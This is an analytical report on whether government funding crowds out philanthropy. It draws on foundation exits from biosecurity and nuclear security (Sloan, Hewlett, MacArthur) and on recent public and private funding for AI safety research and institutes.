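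The American science cuts of 2025 show how foundations respond when public money falls. According to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026), nearly 80% of the science funders who answered a survey had changed their grant-making or were considering it. The Moore Foundation set aside $55 million for about 400 postdoctoral researchers, and the Simons Foundation committed $45 million to help universities in New York hire junior faculty. Some smaller foundations moved into subjects that the administration had targeted, such as climate research. This looks like crowding out in reverse, and a common cause is less likely than usual because the cuts were driven by politics rather than by a reduced need for research. But foundations and other nonprofits provided only about 15% of the nearly $115 billion spent on research at American universities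 and research institutes in 2023, so they would have had to give two-thirds more to replace a loss of a tenth of the total. Congress passed a nearly flat budget, so foundations never faced the 37% cut that the White House had proposed. The survey also doesn't show whether they gave more overall or mostly redirected their existing giving.

Nuclear security has so few large funders that a crowd-out rate for the field would be of little use to a donor, even if someone measured it. In an average over 12,000 charities, one donor's unusual decision has little effect, but the MacArthur Foundation alone provided about a third of private nuclear funding before it left the field. Finding out whether public money had anything to do with that departure would require looking at the foundation's reasons for leaving.

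## What happened after foundations left biosecurity and nuclear security

The Sloan, Hewlett and MacArthur foundations each spent more than $20 million on biosecurity or nuclear security and then left. Government funding doesn't seem to have been the main reason any of them left. Sloan left biosecurity after ten years, its usual term for a programme, and Hewlett had always meant its nuclear programme to be temporary. MacArthur left nuclear security after its evaluators saw no clear path to its goal, though a change of leadership probably mattered too. Governments took over only parts of the work, and other donors took years to replace even some of the money.

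### Sloan's ten years in biosecurity

The Sloan Foundation started its biosecurity programme in 2000 and spent $44.1 million on it over the next decade, or about $4.4 million a year. This was a small part of its work. By 2013 it was giving about $75 million a year to all causes, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013*, which summarises an interview with the programme's director. (GiveWell was then running the research project that became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving.)

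One of Sloan's main grantees was the Center for Biosecurity, a research group at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). Sloan also paid for the development of Ready.gov, the US government's campaign to prepare the public for emergencies, and for Interpol to train police to deal with bioterrorism. It supported the Fink Committee, whose report discussed which biological experiments could be dangerous. Other grants went towards better air filters for large buildings and stopping people from ordering the DNA of dangerous viruses by post.

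Sloan believes the programme drew so much attention to biological threats that US government funding for biodefence rose by more than 2,000% between 2000 and 2010. A 2,000% rise is a 21-fold increase, so if annual spending in 2010 was close to the $5.6 billion that researchers counted for 2012, it had grown by roughly $5.3 billion from about $270 million in 2000. This estimate is rough because the two counts may not cover the same programmes.

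The attacks of 2001 explain most of this increase much better than Sloan's grants do. About a year after the programme began, terrorists destroyed the World Trade Center, and somebody posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people. Congress would surely have spent far more on biodefence after that even without Sloan's grants. Olsiewski told GiveWell that attacks make the public aware of bioterrorism and push politicians to act, but that when several years pass without a major attack, the pressure fades and the work is often underfunded.

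Still, even a very small influence would have made Sloan's grants worthwhile. If they caused 1% of the increase, they brought in about $53 million a year, more than the programme cost over its ten years. The attacks came so soon after the programme started that nobody can tell whether its share was 1%, 10% or nothing.

The case that Sloan affected how the government spent its money is stronger. Olsiewski said the government developed guidance on tracking sales of potentially dangerous DNA partly because of Sloan's work, and that Sloan helped interest the FBI in synthetic biology and in amateurs who do biology at home. The anthrax letters explain why Congress wanted to spend more on biodefence, but not why officials began to think about mail-order DNA. Olsiewski ran the programme, so she isn't neutral, but her claim is more specific and much more modest than the one about 2,000%.

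Sloan left biosecurity after ten years because that is how long it usually funds a subject, apart from a few long-running programmes. If public money had driven it out, it would probably have left sooner. Congress gave Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs against biological and other attacks, about $5.6 billion for 2004 to 2013, and Sloan kept making biosecurity grants for six years after that money began. It also kept some involvement in the subject after 2010 by funding work on synthetic biology, including research that could be misused.

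The ten-year rule doesn't completely exclude crowding out, because Sloan makes exceptions to it. Its trustees could have extended the programme, and the billions in public money may have made it easier for them not to. Carnegie and MacArthur had also funded biosecurity and left it by 2013, according to Olsiewski. Three foundations leaving in the years after a huge rise in public funding would fit with crowding out, but she didn't say when or why the other two left. Both were still funding nuclear security at the time, and the government spent billions on that too, so a large public budget was not enough to make them leave a field.

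### Who paid for biosecurity after Sloan

Ready.gov is the clearest case of the government continuing something Sloan had paid for, since the Department of Homeland Security ran the campaign. The Center for Biosecurity survived as the UPMC Center for Health Security, its name by 2013, and later moved to Johns Hopkins University. Its researchers produced the $5.6 billion estimate of federal spending. Many of Sloan's other grantees were still working on biosecurity in 2013, but this doesn't show who was paying them or whether they were doing the same work, because a research group that loses its main donor can survive by taking whatever contracts it can find.

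Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, said in July 2013 that few private funders had stepped in since the Sloan Foundation left biosecurity. When Coefficient Giving looked at the field early on, it knew of only one philanthropic funder with a dedicated biosecurity programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund. Skoll had spent about $1.5 million on biosecurity in 2011, a third of Sloan's average annual spending in the field.

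More foundation money remained in biosecurity if disease surveillance counts as part of the field. The Rockefeller Foundation ran a $21 million programme to support surveillance networks from 2008 to 2011, spending more per year than Sloan had. That programme had also ended by 2013, although Rockefeller, Skoll and the Gates Foundation jointly funded a project to connect regional networks. None of this replaced Sloan's work on dangerous experiments or DNA orders.

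The government was not filling the gap either. Automatic budget cuts in 2013 reduced funding for some of the agencies that worked on biosecurity, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put some of its employees on unpaid leave. A decade of rapid growth in public spending had not solved the problem. In 2011, a bipartisan research centre gave America's readiness for a global biological crisis an F on five of seven criteria.

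Open Philanthropy concluded that a new donor would probably do best to fund advocacy, because the government already played a large part in the field. So public money influenced what Open Philanthropy thought a donor should fund, but didn't deter it from the field.

Open Philanthropy began working on biosecurity about five years after Sloan left and about five years before COVID-19. It has since made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. That is about six times Sloan's total. Government funding doesn't seem to have attracted Open Philanthropy to the field. It first investigated biosecurity when some public budgets were shrinking, and did so because a pandemic might be a global catastrophe.

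It now funds work on screening DNA orders and on the oversight of research that could be misused, as Sloan did, and it supports ultraviolet lamps where Sloan supported air filters. The US government spent tens of billions of dollars on biodefence in the meantime, yet a donor could still find useful things to fund on the same subjects. This suggests the overlap share was low for Sloan's kind of work.

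Alternatively, the problems may have grown. Making DNA has become much cheaper and easier, so more screening might have been necessary even if the government had done everything that seemed sensible in 2010. Either way, a donor who assumed in 2010 that the government was doing enough on these subjects would have been wrong.

### Hewlett's seven years in nuclear security

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which had never made security a central part of its work, started an exploratory nuclear programme in 2008, extended it in 2011 and made the last grants in 2014. Over seven years it made 128 grants worth $24.7 million, or about $3.5 million a year, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), an evaluation that Hewlett commissioned. Hewlett intended from the start to leave the field eventually, but hadn't set a date.

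Political interest in nuclear security helped bring Hewlett into the field. In 2007, four prominent American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, called for a world without nuclear weapons. Barack Obama, who cared about the issue, then won the presidency. Hewlett thought it had a chance to achieve something quickly. Here the government attracted private money without giving grants, because its interest in changing policy made advocacy more likely to succeed.

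Hewlett gave 53% of the money to five organisations. The largest sums went to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace ($4.5 million), the Ploughshares Fund ($3.3 million) and Stanford University ($3 million). Hewlett paid for more advocacy and communications than other nuclear funders did. It was also unusual in giving general support, which a group can spend on whatever it needs, including salaries for people who aren't tied to one project.

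ORS Impact credited the programme with helping nuclear groups run better campaigns. Researchers, advocates and communications staff had learned to work together, which contributed to the Senate's approval of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. ORS Impact also praised a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear power plants, and Hewlett's support for experts in Turkey and Brazil, where hardly any independent groups had worked on nuclear policy.

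These findings rest mainly on 35 interviews and 720 reports by grantees and programme officers. Of the interviewees, 22 were Hewlett grantees, staff or advisers, who had reasons to think well of the programme. The evaluators did not claim that Hewlett alone had secured the treaty. They were also sceptical of the grant reports. Programme officers had judged that more than 80% of grants met their targets, but grantees might have risked future funding by admitting that they had missed a target.

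The other nuclear funders told ORS Impact that they felt blindsided by Hewlett's exit, because Hewlett had worked closely with them for years and then decided to leave without consulting them. They understood that it wanted to pursue other priorities, and nothing in the evaluation suggests that government funding influenced the decision. ORS Impact could not tell who would continue the work in countries such as Turkey and Brazil, or who would coordinate the field.

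MacArthur doesn't seem to have increased its giving much to make up for the loss. It spent about $17 million a year on nuclear security from 2015 to 2020, close to its earlier average of roughly $15 million. Some of Hewlett's grantees did find money elsewhere. ReThink Media, which Hewlett had paid to improve other groups' communications, received $500,000 from Carnegie Corporation of New York for similar work (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment received the same amount. But the list of twenty grants doesn't mention Turkey or Brazil.

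### Why MacArthur left

The MacArthur Foundation began working on nuclear weapons in 1984, largely because board member Jerome Wiesner cared about the subject, according to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. It gave $460 million over the next three decades. In 2015 it reorganised this work as a "Big Bet", its name for a large, time-limited programme with an ambitious goal. The goal was to end production of uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, and to eliminate existing stockpiles.

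As steps towards this goal, MacArthur hoped that the treaties and norms restraining nuclear weapons would be stronger and more stable by 2025, and that governments would negotiate an agreement on weapons material by 2030. It hired ORS Impact, the firm that had evaluated Hewlett's programme, to judge whether MacArthur's grants were leading towards these outcomes.

ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) reports that MacArthur had made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations by June 2020. The evaluators found that grantees had contributed to several decisions, including the closure of a plutonium fuel facility in South Carolina and federal funding for research into running submarines on uranium unsuitable for weapons. They also found that grantees had kept rival countries talking while official relations worsened.

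But the evaluators saw no clear path from these achievements to the goals for 2025 and 2030. The United States had left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, the nuclear agreement with Iran and the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed countries to fly over one another's territory. Talks on a treaty to stop producing weapons material had stalled. Grantees had mostly slowed this decline. The evaluators also thought MacArthur's strategy might be part of the problem, because it hadn't explained well enough how good research and useful meetings would lead to a global agreement.

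After a review in late 2020, MacArthur decided to close the programme earlier than planned, and it announced the decision in February 2021. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that Valerie Chang, who led the nuclear team, explained that every Big Bet had a limited term and a midpoint review, and that the foundation had based its decision on what it learned.

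This explains why the Big Bet ended, but not why MacArthur left a field it had funded for more than 35 years. The evaluators had said success was unlikely unless outside conditions improved and MacArthur changed its strategy. It could have stayed and chosen a more modest goal, such as keeping talks between rivals going, which its grantees had shown they could do.

Internal changes may explain MacArthur's withdrawal from nuclear work. Its new president was reviewing its priorities, and its lead nuclear programme officer had left for another foundation. By mid-2020, nobody with much influence there was making the case for nuclear work. BJS, a commenter on an effective altruism forum, thought that internal politics and shifting priorities had driven the withdrawal, rather than poor results. Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, instead attributes the exits of both Hewlett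 and MacArthur to a lack of measurable progress. The two explanations are compatible, since a programme is most vulnerable to a disappointing evaluation when nobody is defending it.

Onderco gives a similar reason for two earlier exits. The W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations already believed in the 1990s that charitable money had few chances to change nuclear policy significantly. He doesn't name public funding as a reason for any of the four departures. (The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which stayed in the field, paid for his study.)

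The US government influenced MacArthur's decision by abandoning agreements that the foundation's grantees were trying to protect, which made their work look less likely to succeed. The case for leaving describes a different influence, in which the government takes over the grantees' work. Hewlett had entered the field when a president seemed open to new ideas, and MacArthur left after four years of a president who wasn't. In both cases, the government's willingness to act seems to have mattered more to the foundation than how much the government spent.

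### What happened to MacArthur's grantees

MacArthur spent about $30 million more on a final "capstone" programme before it left. It said in *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* that it would leave when these grants ended in 2023. The largest part, $12.8 million, was flexible support for ten organisations that it considered essential to the field. Most of the rest went towards bringing in new people, questioning the theory of nuclear deterrence, and reducing the security risks of using nuclear power to address climate change.

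MacArthur estimated that it had provided about 45% of private funding for nuclear security. Toma's figures, $15 million out of $47 million a year, imply only 32%. The difference may come from the choice of years. If $15 million was 45% of the total, the total was about $33 million, which is close to the figure in the funders' database for 2020 but well below the average for the previous few years. Few fields depend on one foundation for as much of their private funding as either estimate implies.

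The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the group was receiving $400,000 in general support from MacArthur and had an annual budget of $1.6 million and the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff. In *'A big blow'*, Tierney (2021) of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" about the loss of MacArthur's funding. The center had worked with the foundation for more than two decades.

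The final evaluation, the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), drew on interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. All ten of the core organisations had tried to raise money, and nearly half had found at least some money to replace MacArthur's. Most worried about whether they could keep working as before. A couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, while another couple felt confident.

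The evaluators gave this part of the programme their highest rating, "good progress". That seems generous, because more than half of the organisations had found no replacement money when the evaluators spoke to them. Newcomers may have had a harder time. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

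MacArthur was closing several other Big Bets at about the same time. In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees said the nuclear field faced the most acute problems because it had so few other funders. They also said MacArthur's staff had guided them through the process and helped them find other money, so MacArthur's exit seems to have been more considerate than Hewlett's. The staff still thought they should have planned the end of the programme from the beginning and been clearer about it.

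In 2022, Toma expected the loss to be much smaller than $15 million a year because Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on catastrophic risks, planned to give about $10 million a year to nuclear security. That would leave a shortfall of about $5 million a year after 2023 if nothing else changed. But Founders Pledge estimated the field's funding after the withdrawal at about $30 million a year, which implies that other donors had replaced almost nothing, since $47 million minus $15 million is $32 million. Longview's grants may have taken time to grow, or other funders may have given less.

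Even if new donors had replaced all the lost money, some groups would have missed out, because new donors have their own preferences. Toma was most concerned about organisations that had few other large funders, but she didn't think new donors should simply fund whatever MacArthur had funded. She thought that some funders keep weak organisations barely alive for years, and that MacArthur's exit was a chance for some groups to merge or close. BJS also saw the exit as a chance to redirect the field towards the risk of a major war between great powers. If they are right, some of the organisations' losses did little harm to the world, but nobody has checked whether the groups that shrank were the less useful ones.

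There is little sign that the US government took over MacArthur's part of the field. NNSA, the agency that runs the nonproliferation account, renewed a $25 million grant to a group of nine universities and six national laboratories led by the University of California, Berkeley (NNSA 2025). At $5 million a year for five years, the grant equals the shortfall that Toma predicted, but it pays for nuclear science and for training nuclear scientists, not for arguing about deterrence or persuading Congress to ratify a treaty. Because it was a renewal, it is also very unlikely to have been a response to MacArthur's exit.

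### The consortium led by Carnegie

The main organised attempt by private donors to rebuild the field's funding began in April 2025, about two years after MacArthur's final grants were due to end. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced up to $10.2 million in funding, including up to $4 million from Carnegie. The other founding members were Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens (a foundation that works on preventing conflict) and an anonymous donor. The members planned to distribute the money over two years and to raise more, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025).

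Carnegie said it created the consortium because nuclear dangers were rising and because support for research and for training new experts had dwindled. The first reason is a common cause. The second is closer to the standard public-goods model, in which donors give more when somebody else gives less. In the earlier example with two donors who each gave 10, if one left, the other would raise their gift to 18, replacing 80% of the lost money.

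The actual response was much smaller and slower. The consortium's $10.2 million comes to $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give. Even that overstates the new money, because Carnegie, Longview and Founders Pledge already funded nuclear work and might have spent some of it there anyway. Nearly five years passed between MacArthur's announcement and the consortium's first awards.

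The first twelve awards, in January 2026, used slightly more than half of the original commitment. Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation joined the consortium at the same time. A few months earlier, Carnegie had also made seven grants of its own, announced in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). With the $10.7 million that Carnegie and the consortium announced in January, the total is about $13.9 million. That is nearly as much as MacArthur gave in an average year, but most of it doesn't replace MacArthur's funding, because Carnegie was already a major funder before MacArthur left.

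The consortium also funds different work from MacArthur. Three of its first twelve projects, which received a quarter of the money, concern nuclear risks in space, and several others deal with crises, wargames or computer models of escalation. Only one, an estimate of China's nuclear programme, appears to deal directly with stocks of weapons material, which were the focus of MacArthur's Big Bet. All seven of Carnegie's 2025 grants were for studying how new technologies, such as AI, affect nuclear risks.

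The terms of the grants have changed as well. In its second call for proposals, in April 2026, the consortium offered between $50,000 and $1 million for projects lasting up to three years. It capped indirect costs, such as rent and administration, at 15%. The consortium said it would not usually prioritize general public campaigns, or meetings and publications without a clear route to better decisions. Carnegie Corporation of New York expected to announce the winners in late autumn or winter 2026.

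These rules make sense for donors who have seen Hewlett and MacArthur struggle to show results. They are less helpful to a group that has lost general support. In 2025, the Arms Control Association and two partner organisations won $500,000 from Carnegie. That is more than MacArthur's $400,000, but the three groups have to use it to develop safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations. MacArthur's money could have paid for an analyst to answer questions from Congress on whatever treaty was in the news.

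### What three departures can show

| | Sloan, biosecurity | Hewlett, nuclear security | MacArthur, nuclear security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of grants | 2000–2010 | 2008–2014 | 1984–2023 |
| Average per year | $4.4 million | $3.5 million | About $15 million |
| Likely reasons for leaving | End of its usual ten-year term | Temporary programme; other priorities | Goal out of reach; new leaders and priorities |
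| Later private funding | Open Philanthropy, from about 2015 | Carnegie, for some grantees | Longview; Carnegie's consortium, from 2026 |
| Work the government continued | Ready.gov; guidance on DNA sales | None apparent | None apparent |

Biosecurity eventually attracted far more private money than it had lost, while nuclear security has recovered only partly. Open Philanthropy's decision to prioritize biosecurity, to which it has given $260 million, probably explains most of the difference. No donor of that size has done the same for nuclear security. Public funding is a weaker explanation because the government spends billions in both fields.

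Nobody knows what these foundations would have done if public budgets had been smaller. Finding out would require comparing them with similar foundations in similar fields where government funding had not grown. Carnegie offers a partial comparison. It has funded nuclear security since 1983, faced the same public budgets as Hewlett and MacArthur, and stayed when they left. The size of the public budget therefore can't by itself explain why they left, although it might have influenced some foundations more than others.

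The foundations' own explanations help explain why they left, though they may be incomplete. A foundation that left because the government had taken over its work would have good reason to say so, since most foundations would consider that a success. Sloan comes close to saying this. MacArthur had to explain an unpopular decision to people who depended on it, but it cited a limited term and a distant goal instead. This is fairly good evidence that MacArthur didn't think the government was doing the job.

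These cases also show that a government with a large budget does not always take over work that a foundation stops funding. It took over Ready.gov, a public information campaign that fitted easily into a department's normal work. But the work on dangerous research and DNA orders still needed private money years later, and MacArthur's core grantees were mostly looking for other donors.

Even if Sloan had left only because public biodefence spending grew, the crowd-out rate would be less than 0.1% (Sloan's $4.4 million a year divided by an increase of about $5.3 billion). An economist would call that practically no crowding out, but the field would still have lost one of its few private funders.

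## AI safety: government institutes and private money since 2023

Governments spend many times more than donors on nuclear security and biosecurity, but the reverse seems to be true of AI safety. The British and American safety institutes have about $90 million a year between them, while philanthropists gave perhaps $450 million to $750 million to AI safety in 2024. Public money on that scale can't have replaced much of what donors do. A donor who wonders whether the field still needs them probably has less reason to worry about governments than about the founders and staff of AI companies, who have promised to give away far more than any institute spends.

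### What the institutes cost and what they do

Britain opened its safety institute, now the UK AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Its ministry, DSIT, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million for testing and research but didn't say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spends the money evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

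The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two officials of the standards agency that houses CAISI, puts CAISI's budget at $11 million and the request for fiscal year 2027 at $28 million. The same request would cut the agency's laboratory programmes by 14% overall, so the administration sees CAISI as a priority. But some of its reasons have little to do with safety. It wants CAISI to test AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also to speed up American innovation and help American companies dominate foreign competitors.

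CAISI may not get the $28 million. Congress was still negotiating the 2027 budget in the weeks before a stopgap funding law was due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. CAISI also has a weak legal basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to approve the money each year.

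At $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is about $80 million, which brings the total for the two institutes to $91 million, excluding the new British money. Canada and Australia also have institutes, so the worldwide total is higher.

Only part of this government money could directly replace a donor's grant. The UK institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, who test AI models and do their own research, often with early access to models that outsiders can't use. A donor couldn't have bought that access. But a government grant to a university group could replace a donor's, because a donor might have funded the group to do the same work.

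The UK institute has run at least three grant programmes for outsiders:

| Programme | Size | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 projects, up to £1 million each |
| Systemic Safety | £8.5 million | 20 projects in the first phase |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Up to £200,000 each |

The Systemic Safety figures come from Granted AI, a grants database, and the Challenge Fund figures come from the UK government. The three programmes total £40.5 million, which over three years would be £13.5 million a year, or roughly a fifth of the institute's budget. The real share must be lower, because other organisations paid for part of the Alignment Project. So most of the institute's money goes on work that donors weren't funding, at least not directly.

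Testing by an institute could still make some grants less useful. If a donor pays an independent group to check whether models can help people make pathogens, and the institute runs much the same checks with better access, the donor's money adds less. But donors and institutes have also divided this work. Coefficient Giving paid for Cybench, a set of tasks for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and supported LAB-Bench, which helps to measure biological risks. Testers, some of whom work for governments, now use both before companies release new models, so in this case public testing made the donor's grants more valuable.

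### How much philanthropists spend

The estimate that philanthropists spent $450 million to $750 million on AI safety in 2024 is rough. Coefficient Giving estimated that they spent $9 billion to $15 billion on limiting climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety a year later, and dividing by 20 gives the range. The range reflects only the uncertainty about climate giving. The total would also change under a different definition of AI safety, such as one that excluded work on today's cybersecurity problems.

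The figure is also out of date. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants alone rose from about $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving gave $36 million in 2026 to Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI models under control. That grant, which may cover several years, is as large as the whole Alignment Project.

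Private giving grew quickly while governments were building their institutes, but the totals alone don't show that public money attracted it. The joint programmes allow a closer look because the partners gave money to the same fund.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

One programme funded jointly by government and philanthropy began before any of the institutes existed. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, invited proposals for making machine-learning systems safe even in conditions their designers hadn't foreseen. NSF planned to award $20 million over two years, in about nine grants a year of up to $1.5 million each (*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave NSF $5 million of the planned total, or a quarter, to pass on to researchers.

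NSF later announced $10.9 million for eleven projects, slightly more than it had planned for one year. The programme's second and last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. It is unclear how much NSF awarded after that deadline, so $10.9 million may not be the final total.

If NSF would otherwise have spent its $15 million on unrelated computer science, every dollar from Open Philanthropy drew three public dollars into AI safety. But the value of that money depends on the projects it funded. Most of the eleven concern robots, self-driving cars, power grids and other autonomous systems. One, at Harvard, is about the safety of generative AI such as ChatGPT, and another, at two universities in California and Illinois, is about checking AI systems that generate sequences such as text.

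Suppose a donor provided a quarter of every award, or $2.7 million in total, but thinks that only those two projects matter. If all eleven cost the same, the two received about $2 million, so the donor could have funded both by itself and kept $700,000. A donor who values all eleven got $10.9 million of research for the same $2.7 million. The overlap share matters in joint programmes too, because a donor who adds money to a public fund also accepts the public funder's choice of projects.

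This sum leaves out the prestige that NSF grants carry in American universities. A professor who wins one may hire students who stay in AI safety for decades, though nobody seems to have measured whether that happened.

The programme is weak evidence of crowding in. Open Philanthropy had funded AI safety for years and counted this grant as AI safety giving. Without NSF, it would probably have spent most of the $5 million on other AI safety projects. NSF may have influenced where the money went, but there is little reason to think it increased the total.

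### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million from governments, companies and private funders. The project funds alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7.5%, with an average award of roughly £450,000.

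The extra £12 million is weaker evidence of public money attracting private money than it first appears. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half, and the other £6.4 million or so came from a mix of sources whose breakdown is unpublished. The table sorts the backers by type, using the list on the UK AI Security Institute's website.

| Type of backer | Founding partners, 2025 | Joined by February 2026 |
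|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | UK and Canadian safety institutes, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | Australian safety institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Venture investors | Safe AI Fund | Sympatico Ventures |
| Philanthropic and research organisations | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, CIFAR | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy |

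Some of these labels are debatable. For instance, CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, gets much of its money from governments. But only two of the six newcomers are clearly philanthropic, so philanthropy provided at most £6.4 million of the increase, and probably much less.

How much of that money was new to the field depends on what each partner would otherwise have done with it. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund exists to support AI safety, so its contribution almost certainly came at the expense of other AI safety projects. Renaissance Philanthropy works across many areas of science, so some of its money is more likely to have been new to the field. Suppose the two together gave £3.2 million and would have spent three quarters of it on AI safety anyway. The project would then have brought £800,000 of new philanthropy into the field, or about 5p for every £1 in the original fund,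 while other AI safety groups would have lost £2.4 million.

Company money raises a different problem, because it may not add to total spending on AI safety. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the company's £5.6 million contribution complements its own alignment work, and that the hardest problems need independent teams with different approaches. The money was all new to the field if it came from, say, OpenAI's marketing budget, but taking it from the company's own safety research would have moved existing funds to independent teams without increasing the total. OpenAI could also have had commercial reasons to give, since the UK institute tests its models and the gift was good publicity.

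The British government has attracted even larger company contributions in kind. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new state laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in credits for using their AI models. The laboratory has £100 million in public money. At face value, the credits are worth up to £2 for each public pound, but the companies will spend much less than that because the credits are priced far above the cost of serving one more customer. The companies also get a government laboratory whose staff know how to use their products.

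AI progress is an obvious common cause of the growth in both government and private funding. OpenAI said it joined the Alignment Project because alignment has to keep pace as AI systems become more capable and autonomous. NSF gave nearly the same reason for its programme three years earlier. A leap in AI ability could also hide crowding out, as the flood did in the earlier example. Donors alarmed by a new model might raise their giving by $200 million, when they would have raised it by $220 million without the government institutes.

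The Alignment Project may have helped donors more by assessing applicants than by raising money. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide evaluate AI safety grants seriously, and donors can't spend faster than these people can assess proposals. The institute's reviewers read over 800 proposals, many from people AI safety donors might never have met. The grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who are trying to make the training of AI models more predictable.

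A donor who already knows the field will learn less from some of the other awards. One went to LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI systems that are safe by design. Bengio is one of the most famous researchers in AI, so a specialist donor would already know of his group. He also sits on the project's advisory board, as does the head of Redwood Research. The advisers guide the research agenda, while other reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals.

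The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the institute considered a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other grant programmes for academics. It gave no reason for the change, which left researchers who had planned to apply without the money they expected and 41 shortlisted projects from the first round unfunded. At the average award, funding all 41 would cost about £18 million. Some were surely weaker than the winners, but an interested donor would have a list of projects that had already been checked.

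Neither joint programme has yet given researchers steady funding. NSF took applications twice, and the Alignment Project has held one round. If a donor leaves because such a programme has started, the programme may have ended a year later.

### Where donors say more money is needed

In October 2025, nearly two years after the first government institutes opened, Coefficient Giving argued that AI safety still needed many more donors. It argued that the field needed a more varied group of funders, that it had too little money for the size of the risk, and that there were now more good projects to fund. It said AI progress had drawn in qualified researchers, given them better tools and made politicians more interested.

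The comparison with climate giving is weak evidence for this argument, because climate philanthropy could itself be too large or too small, and a problem that is cheaper to address can need less money even if it's just as serious. The growth in good projects is better evidence. Coefficient Giving's technical grants more than tripled in a year, while its staff judged that the quality of what it funded stayed about the same. If public money had taken the best opportunities, quality should have fallen.

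In 2026 some donors began to argue that research had enough money but advocacy didn't. They pointed out that large research groups were receiving tens of millions of dollars, while groups that lobby Congress for AI safety had tiny budgets compared with the AI industry's. Research also helps only if companies use the results, and a company racing its competitors may not do so unless the law requires it.

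American tax law helps explain the difference. An ordinary charity can take tax-deductible gifts, but it can do only limited lobbying and can't campaign for candidates. A social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4), can lobby without limit, but gifts to it aren't deductible. Foundations can support such groups only under restrictive rules and mostly avoid them. Individual donors have more freedom, so they may be able to fund work that the largest funders can't.

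Donors pay more to fund lobbying than research because they can't deduct gifts for lobbying from their taxable income. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity for research saves about $341,000 in federal tax, so the gift costs about $659,000. At that cost, the donor could give $659,000 to lobbying instead. Lobbying is the better choice if each dollar does at least 1.5 times as much good there. That isn't an extreme requirement if lobbying groups are as short of money as their supporters believe, though lobbying is also harder to evaluate because much of it happens in private.

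There were reasonable objections. Some ordinary charities that campaign publicly about AI risk also struggle to raise money, so a group's tax status doesn't reliably show whether it is neglected. Coefficient Giving also funds more policy work than some critics had counted.

By the autumn, advocacy looked less neglected. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that large sums were going into American elections. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, gave $40 million during the year to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards. Election money may help a candidate win, but it doesn't pay anyone to explain a bill to a committee. And a group that wants stricter rules for Anthropic may not want Anthropic's money, since the source of funding matters so much in policy work.

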